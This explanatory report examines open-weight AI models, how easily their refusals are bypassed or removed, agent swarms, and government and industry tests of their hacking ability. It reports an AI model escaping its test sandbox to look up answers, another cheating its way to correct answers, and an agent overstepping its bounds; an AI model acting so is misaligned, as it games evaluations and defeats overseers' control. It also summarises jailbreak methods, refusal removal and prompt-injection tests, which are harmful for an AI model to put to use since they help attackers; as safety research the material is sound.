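# Open-weight AI models with weak safeguards and the misuse of agent swarms

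## Open-weight models, safeguards and agent swarms

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website or a paid API. Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT are closed. Chinese companies make the best-known open-weight families (Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen), and several American companies also publish weights.

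Developers generally train both open-weight and closed models to refuse harmful requests. They can also monitor how people use a closed model and cut off a customer, but they can't do this with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. The worry is that a criminal group or a hostile state could take such a model, remove its refusals, and use many copies of it for computer break-ins or fraud.

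### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A language model converts text into numbers, then performs many multiplications and additions on them to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the values it multiplies by. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines them as the numbers that set how a model "prioritizes different aspects of its input data". Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the predictions, so whatever the model learns, from French grammar to programming, ends up in them. A model can have trillions of weights. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

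Anyone who has a model's weights, and the comparatively short program that runs them, can run the model offline, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and pass the altered version on. The largest models, though, need expensive hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 217 gigabytes, which rules out an ordinary laptop. People without such machines can rent them, or buy access from a hosting company that has downloaded the weights. Within about a day of the release of K3's weights in July 2026, several American hosts had announced that they would offer the model.

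Open-weight and open-source AI are different, although companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) traces "open source" to the free software movement, whose founders held that users should be free to run, study, modify and share a program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, counts the training data as a key element of a fully open-source AI model, so a model released with only its weights does not qualify.

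The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options for releasing a model on a scale. At one end are models that a company keeps entirely to itself, followed by several kinds of controlled access and then downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4. At the other end, the developer publishes weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. Licences also vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, whereas the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists a licence specific to that model. The choice of licence does little to prevent misuse, because people who intend to misuse a model can ignore the terms.

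### Two layers of protection

Refusal training means training a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy of the model includes them. System-level safeguards are protections around a hosted model: classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse), monitoring, and account bans. These run on the host's servers, so they do not cover copies run elsewhere.

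Someone might ask a model for an e-mail that appears to come from a hospital's IT department and gets staff to type their passwords into a fake page. If the developer hosts the model, a classifier on its servers may block the request. If the request gets through, the model will probably decline because of its refusal training. The user might then persuade it by claiming that the e-mail is for a staff training exercise, but a second classifier may block the answer before it reaches the user. Even if the answer gets through, the developer may have a record of the requests. An account that requests such e-mails for forty hospitals stands out, and the developer can close it and then adjust the classifier so that the same trick works less well next time.

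If the same person downloads the model, their requests never leave their machine, so the developer can't scan them or close an account. Only refusal training remains, and the user can try to get around it for as long as they like. Sometimes asking again is enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when the task was reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past this with a few repeat attempts.

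A user can also change the weights so that the model stops refusing, or download a version that somebody else has changed. These are often labeled "abliterated" or "uncensored". Published refusal rates are for the developer's original release and do not apply to modified versions.

A model hosted by a third company falls between the two cases. The host can add its own classifiers and bans, but the developer has no technical means of making every host do so, and users who dislike one host's rules can go to another.

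Closed models can also be misused. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes users getting past refusals by phrasing requests as poems, and people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence. But the developer of a closed model has a second layer of safeguards beyond the model's refusals and can repair both.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual malicious users. But a motivated user can still find a copy that someone has already saved or uploaded elsewhere. Existing copies also make flaws harder to correct. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, since anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it indefinitely.

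The time before release is unusually important because the developer can still withhold or change the model, which it cannot do for copies already in circulation. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face two weeks later, on 28 August.

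### Agents, harnesses and swarms

A model by itself only produces output such as text. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it takes actions toward a goal. The software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. At each turn, the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or gets stuck.

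Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a harmless example. In an internal test, the company's newest model built a simulator of human walking and improved the program controlling the simulated body. Across 167 missions, it ran experiments, diagnosed what had gone wrong and tried again. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. An agent attacking a network works through the same kind of loop, with different tools and a different goal.

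An agent swarm is many agents working in parallel toward the goal of one operator, the person or group that directs them. Unlike unrelated agents, those in a swarm share tasks or information. For example, if one agent finds a working password, the others can use it. The technique is not inherently harmful, and Moonshot's website lists "Agent Swarm" as a showcase next to slides and spreadsheets.

### Three ways agents do harm

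Discussions of dangerous agents tend to run together three situations that have different causes and need different remedies.

In the first case, a malicious operator directs the agents, and they do what the operator wants. Missing refusals matter most directly here, because a model that refuses harmful requests could turn the operator down. Open weights also help the operator most in this case, since no host can switch the agents off.

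In the second, an attacker takes over an agent that belongs to someone else, such as by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent will read. The agent's owner is then a victim. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a milder, related case. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Claude is a closed model, so the problem is not limited to open weights. But published weights can make it worse, because attackers can study a model's weaknesses in private and then try them on products built from it or on similar closed models.

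In the third, an agent does harm that nobody ordered. During a test in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and looked up the test's answers online. No attacker was involved, and the testers had not asked for this. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the episode drew scrutiny to the model. Better refusals would not obviously have helped, because there was no harmful request to refuse.

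The cases can overlap, since a criminal's swarm may well do things the criminal never intended. Still, the case with a malicious operator is most closely connected to weak safeguards in open-weight models.

### The benefits of open weights

The most practical benefit is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to anyone. The next benefit is lower cost, because users of published weights pay only for computing, and competition among hosts pushes the price down. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that the cost of running open models fell between sixfold and fiftyfold over three years. Citing a Mozilla report, it adds that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. This benefits users but leaves less money to fund new models.

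Research also depends on access to weights, which lets scientists inspect a model's inner workings, repeat each other's experiments and look for flaws that the developer missed. AISI relies on such access for some of its safety research. Smaller groups can also adapt models they could not afford to train. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. *People's Daily* is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but Bengio and colleagues make the same general point about under-resourced languages.

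Open weights also make users less dependent on a handful of companies. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it is. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in 2024 that open weights spread control of the AI market beyond a few large developers. Some people extend this argument to models' refusals. The programmer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

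Refusals sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) describes a security incident at Hugging Face in which an agent overstepped its bounds. Safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping with the investigation, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's operations and contained the intrusion. This is a single case, and the account comes from an alliance of companies that favour open models, but it does show that other companies' safeguards can hinder defenders.

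Few participants in the debate reject open weights altogether. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, has acknowledged the public value of ordinary open models and denied ever seeking a general ban. He objects to the strongest open models, whose safeguards are hard to preserve after release. Bengio and colleagues likewise accept that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The debate is mainly about how capable a model can be before the risks of releasing its weights outweigh the benefits, and whether current models have reached that point.

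### The main developers and their models

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It released those of the improved K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model due for open release had previously scored so high against the leading closed models.

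Z.ai, also called Zhipu, began offering GLM-5.4, a newer model than GLM-5.3, to subscribers on 23 November 2026. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, from October, has 552 billion parameters and has drawn attention for performing well at a low price. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in July and promised to publish its weights.

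*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) tracks these releases. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, was the top open model in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 20 October, just before K3.1 Pro appeared. Brand and Lambert judged Beam 1.0, from the start-up Reflection, the strongest American model under a permissive licence. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super is smaller and can run on a powerful laptop. OpenAI and Meta have also published weights.

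Companies have commercial reasons to give such expensive products away. Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines.

### From a release to harm

A criminal group that wants to break into company networks with one of these models can download the weights. It can get around refusals by using an unrestricted copy or by repeating its requests. The model must also be able to find software flaws, write exploits (code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow), and keep a long plan on track. Researchers test these skills together in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent attempts an attack from beginning to end. The best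 open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a lag called the capability gap.

With enough skill, the group can add agents and try many targets at once if it can pay for the computing and coordinate the agents. The agents also need a weakness to exploit, such as an unpatched server, a reused password or an employee who answers messages from strangers.

A failure at any of these points stops or shrinks the attack. Even if every step succeeds, the group might have done much the same with a closed model, ordinary hacking tools or hired help. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do by other means. Bengio and colleagues warn that this risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can together greatly increase the danger even if each one looked acceptable when it came out.

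## How weak the safeguards are, and how unrestricted copies spread

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the only safeguard is the model's refusal training. This can fail in three ways. The model may never refuse, because nothing in the request looks malicious. It may refuse at first but comply once the user rewords or repeats the request. Or someone may have changed the weights so that the model hardly ever refuses. Better training could make a model recognise more harmful requests and resist more rewording, but it does little against a person who can edit the weights.

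Most of the detailed measurements concern two models from Z.ai: GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and its successor GLM-5.3, from August.

### Requests that do not look malicious

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two tests of how the model handles requests for help with hacking, with conflicting results.

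For one test, CAISI wrote 30 single questions about planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and getting past common security defences. Each one clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, so without a stated purpose it would be hard to say whether the model should refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions.

For the other test, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many turns each model completed, up to 300, before it refused to continue or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse on any of the 10 tasks.

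The model usually refused users who stated a malicious intention, but it worked on exploits when they didn't state one. The most likely reason is that its refusal training taught it to recognise malicious wording, which an exploit task need not contain. Security professionals also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, and their technical work is much the same as an attacker's.

Misuse is harder for a model to recognize when it works as an agent. A question to a chatbot usually contains the whole request, so the model can judge it at once. An agent works in many small steps, such as reading a file, running a program, finding out why it crashed and changing a line. Few of these steps look alarming, and the operator's purpose may not appear in the text the model processes. An operator with several agents could also divide a job so that no single agent receives all of it.

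CAISI's two tests differ in format as well as in stated purpose, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. The sample is also small, with ten tasks from a single benchmark, all involving the same piece of software. But the result fits what other testers have found. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking exercises and simulated attacks on whole networks, and describes its tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". In a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes found that its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. They tested the version that Moonshot was hosting itself, so this weakness is not confined to downloaded copies.

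SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and reportedly found no refusals. Refusal rates depend heavily on the requests used. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks but appeared fairly cautious on the 30 questions. SaferAI's finding is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's requests were more like the exploit tasks. A single refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also explains what the requests were and whether the model was answering questions or acting as an agent.

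GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore measure the model's willingness to answer, not how useful its answers would be.

Harmful hacking requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones by their text alone, as Hugging Face found when it could not rely on closed models to investigate its own break-in. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) connects the failure to forensic work, which involves submitting large volumes of real attack material. A defender studying an attack may send a model much the same text as a criminal preparing one. Training a model to refuse everything that resembles an attack would stop some criminals,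 but it would also stop defenders from using the model to respond to attacks.

### Rewording and repetition

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and used the most effective one for its main measurement. Even with that jailbreak, the model complied with only a small share of the openly malicious hacking questions. The jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed, and an answer can count as compliance without containing anything an attacker could use.

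GLM-5.2 also did fairly well against outsiders who try to take over someone else's agent. CAISI hid instructions in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the public attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones. This resistance does not stop an agent's owner from using it to do harm.

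A new excuse can work better than a public jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested how the reason given for a request affects compliance in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Each test was a single question and answer, with no jailbreak. The testers framed the same requests in three ways: with a harmful intention stated, with no reason given, and as a question from a researcher. The models complied 17% of the time with the harmful framing and 42% of the time with the researcher framing.

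Around a third of the models' responses gave help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway, so a test based only on warnings would have counted those answers as refusals.

Protection was also uneven across subjects. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (how a group avoids detection), planning by agents and autonomous operations. This gap matters for the misuse of agents, which involves planning and automation. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers trained their models on the questions they expected people to ask.

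These averages should be read with caution because the 27 models ranged from 7 billion parameters to the developers' largest, and two were unrestricted copies, which raised the overall figures. Open and closed models were mixed in the ranking. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. A developer can evidently release an open-weight model with good refusals, but it can't stop later users from removing them.

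Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on a harder kind of request, to attack a critical system. The model refused when asked outright, so the researchers tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each, in a simulation that put no real system at risk (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

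The model complied in 64% of attempts when testers used the cover story that it was taking part in a red-team exercise, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. It complied in 92% when they used a kind of control over its reasoning that anyone who runs the weights has. After the refusals were removed from the weights, it complied every time.

With only fifty attempts, sampling error alone could put the true success rate for the cover story anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The exact figure hardly matters to an attacker, because retrying on a private machine takes only a little computing time. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. In practice, a model might repeatedly refuse a particular request, and the user would then have to change the story.

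### Removing refusals from the weights

Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, so someone with the weights can disable refusals while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way, so it describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

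The Anthropic team itself removed the refusals from GLM-5.3. According to Vonk, this took about 2,200 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run large AI models, and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. The 100% compliance rate comes from the simulated attacks, so it does not mean that the altered model would answer any request.

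Larger models evidently cost more to alter, but the price stays small next to the cost of the hardware they need. In earlier work, researchers spent under $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters, ten times as many, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Researchers have also removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

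Removing a model's safeguards takes skill and money, but only one person has to do it. Once that person uploads the altered weights, anyone can download them. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

How much ability a model keeps when it is altered is less certain. Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 did as well on science questions as the original. That result rules out heavy general damage, but science questions are short. An agent that attacks a network has to follow a long plan, and flaws that short questions don't reveal could still matter there. Other altered models have lost some performance, and the results vary with the method and the care taken, so someone who downloads an unrestricted copy from a stranger can't assume it works as well as Anthropic's. Compliance is more predictable. The two unrestricted copies in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied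 with 89% and 100% of requests.

### The comparison with Claude

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. However, only the cover story could be tried on both Claude and GLM-5.3. The Claude models refused it, whereas GLM-5.3 accepted it in most attempts. The other two methods could not be used on Claude, because Anthropic's API does not allow that kind of control over the model's reasoning and the company does not publish its weights.

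Hosted Claude models also have system-level safeguards, such as the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5. The comparison is therefore between a model alone and a complete service. It fairly reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but it doesn't show how much better Claude's refusal training is by itself. If Claude's weights leaked, its refusals could presumably be removed too. Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which suggests that some work against the hosted service.

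*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that selected security partners got early access in controlled environments. Of these measures, only the refusal training is part of the published weights.

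A finding that open weights are dangerous serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because the company sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that Anthropic describes the release as "without meaningful safeguards" but leaves out the two weeks Z.ai said it spent on safety testing and hardening. Both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added in those weeks turned out to be removable.

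Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of its adjectives and its choice of comparison, but a weaker reason to doubt its measurements. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat them. AISI, which sells no models, agrees with the general finding that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

### Unrestricted copies on Hugging Face

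Most people who want an unrestricted copy don't need to make one. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This is a count of tags, so an altered version of a weak old model counts as much as one of GLM-5.3, and it misses untagged copies and copies on other sites. It does show that unrestricted copies are easy to find on the same site where people get the originals.

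Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers unrestricted copies. Someone who removes a model's refusals allows it to write malicious code, among many other things, but hasn't necessarily designed it for that purpose, since novelists as well as ransomware gangs could download the same copy.

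In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. The same uploader kept other unrestricted models on the site, including a second version of GLM-5.3 available to people who accepted some conditions. The uploader claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. That is within the range Anthropic measured for its own altered copy, but the uploader is advertising a lack of refusals and so has an incentive to quote a low number. By November the uploader was also offering an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

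Other models with equally direct descriptions remained on the site. One was a GLM-5.3 copy whose creators described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

The October case suggests that a rule about purpose may achieve little, because an uploader can delete the words about hacking and post the same weights under a blander description. Tech Against Terrorism found the same weakness in the models themselves, where claiming to be a researcher more than doubled the compliance rate. A rule about what a model can do, or whether it still refuses harmful requests, would be harder to evade. But the platform would have to test a very large number of uploads, and the rule would also catch copies whose makers had no interest in hacking.

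Critics object mainly to how easy it is to get unrestricted copies. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys" in this respect. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks giving everybody finished copies is very different. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, called the copies "certainly problematic" and warned that capabilities close to those of the best closed models are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so Kurtz has a commercial interest in the warning.

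People who make the tools see it differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, describes the safety training as "censorship" and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the altered model has no purpose of its own, and whoever carries out an attack is responsible for it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every unrestricted copy is meant for crime, but not to Woodward's objection, which holds even if most people who download the copies are harmless. Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

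The disagreement is partly about who would be stopped if the finished copies were harder to get. For the largest models, that may be few people. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, and a group that can rent such hardware for a long campaign can probably also afford $1,200 and find someone able to remove the refusals. The finished copies matter more for small models, because people who couldn't alter the weights themselves can run these models on an ordinary computer. There are more of these users, but the models they can run are weaker.

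Hosting could remove this trade-off. Someone with enough hardware could run an unrestricted copy of a very large model and sell access to it. Customers would need only an account, not expensive hardware or technical skill, but they would lose the privacy of running a model on their own machines because the host could read their requests. Tech Against Terrorism warns of such a service operating from a country with permissive laws.

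## How well open-weight agents carry out intrusions

A model that complies with every request is of little use to an attacker unless it can also carry out an intrusion, which usually has four stages. First, the attacker finds a way in. Second, if this is a software flaw, the attacker needs an exploit for it. Third, because the first computer rarely holds anything valuable, the attacker moves through the network, using passwords and permissions found on one machine to reach the next. Finally, the attacker copies the data out.

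Most tests cover only part of this. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws. ExploitBench, built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, measures how far a model gets in exploiting a flaw that the testers point out. Cyber ranges cover movement through a network and the theft at the end, but AISI's ranges start after the break-in. The security research company Irregular built CyScenarioBench because tests of isolated tasks miss how each step in a real attack depends on the ones before it.

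### The British comparison of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It used 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography, reverse engineering and website attacks, grouped by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

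GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, got about as far. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was never among the leading models at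 hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

AISI measures these gaps as the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the closed model it matches. This measure can hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly, as they did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. AISI warned that it could not predict from this comparison whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

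### Building exploits

CAISI found a similar difference when it tested GLM-5.2. It used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, each with 16 markers of progress. The lowest markers show that the model has reached the flawed code or made the program crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. CAISI reports the share of markers each model reached. It also used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

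| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the scores compare the models' capabilities. With those safeguards on, an ordinary customer would get less help from the closed models.

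CAISI combines results from different benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then fits the abilities and difficulties to the observed results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.6, which gives the same four-month gap as AISI's short tasks. However, a single ability score can't show that a model is good at one stage of an attack and poor at another.

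GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. They also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

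After testing GLM-5.2, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later it published results for GLM-5.3, which are covered in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). With one attempt at each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It reached the highest of the benchmark's five levels on eight tasks, seven of them with arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task and GLM-5.2 on none.

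The institute nearly reported the opposite, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades exploits, so any exploits it wrote there scored nothing. The testers changed three settings for how the harness handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose almost fourteenfold.

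A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, and attackers can try as many set-ups as they like. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

GLM-5.3's 8.34 points are 52% of the maximum, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, or 61%, but counted the best of three attempts. The set-ups differ too much to say which model is better, but the results suggest that an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at this one skill about four months after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

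### Attacks on whole networks

Skill at building exploits and skill at attacking a network don't always go together. Kimi K3 is the clearest example. In joint tests by the British and American institutes, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the top American models.

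On The Last Ones, however, K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten runs, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. K3's two results are compatible because an attacker inside a company network can often rely on stolen passwords and badly configured services. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and directed it to do so.

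Irregular saw the same progress on CyScenarioBench. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero, and closed models began to solve scenarios only in early 2026. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but never finished a scenario. K3 was the first open-weight model to finish one, Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

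In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a scenario as completed after one success makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert defenders.

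Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models of June 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by AISI on 8 December, reports results from three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Both models used the same harness and hacking tools and had no internet access (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as released.

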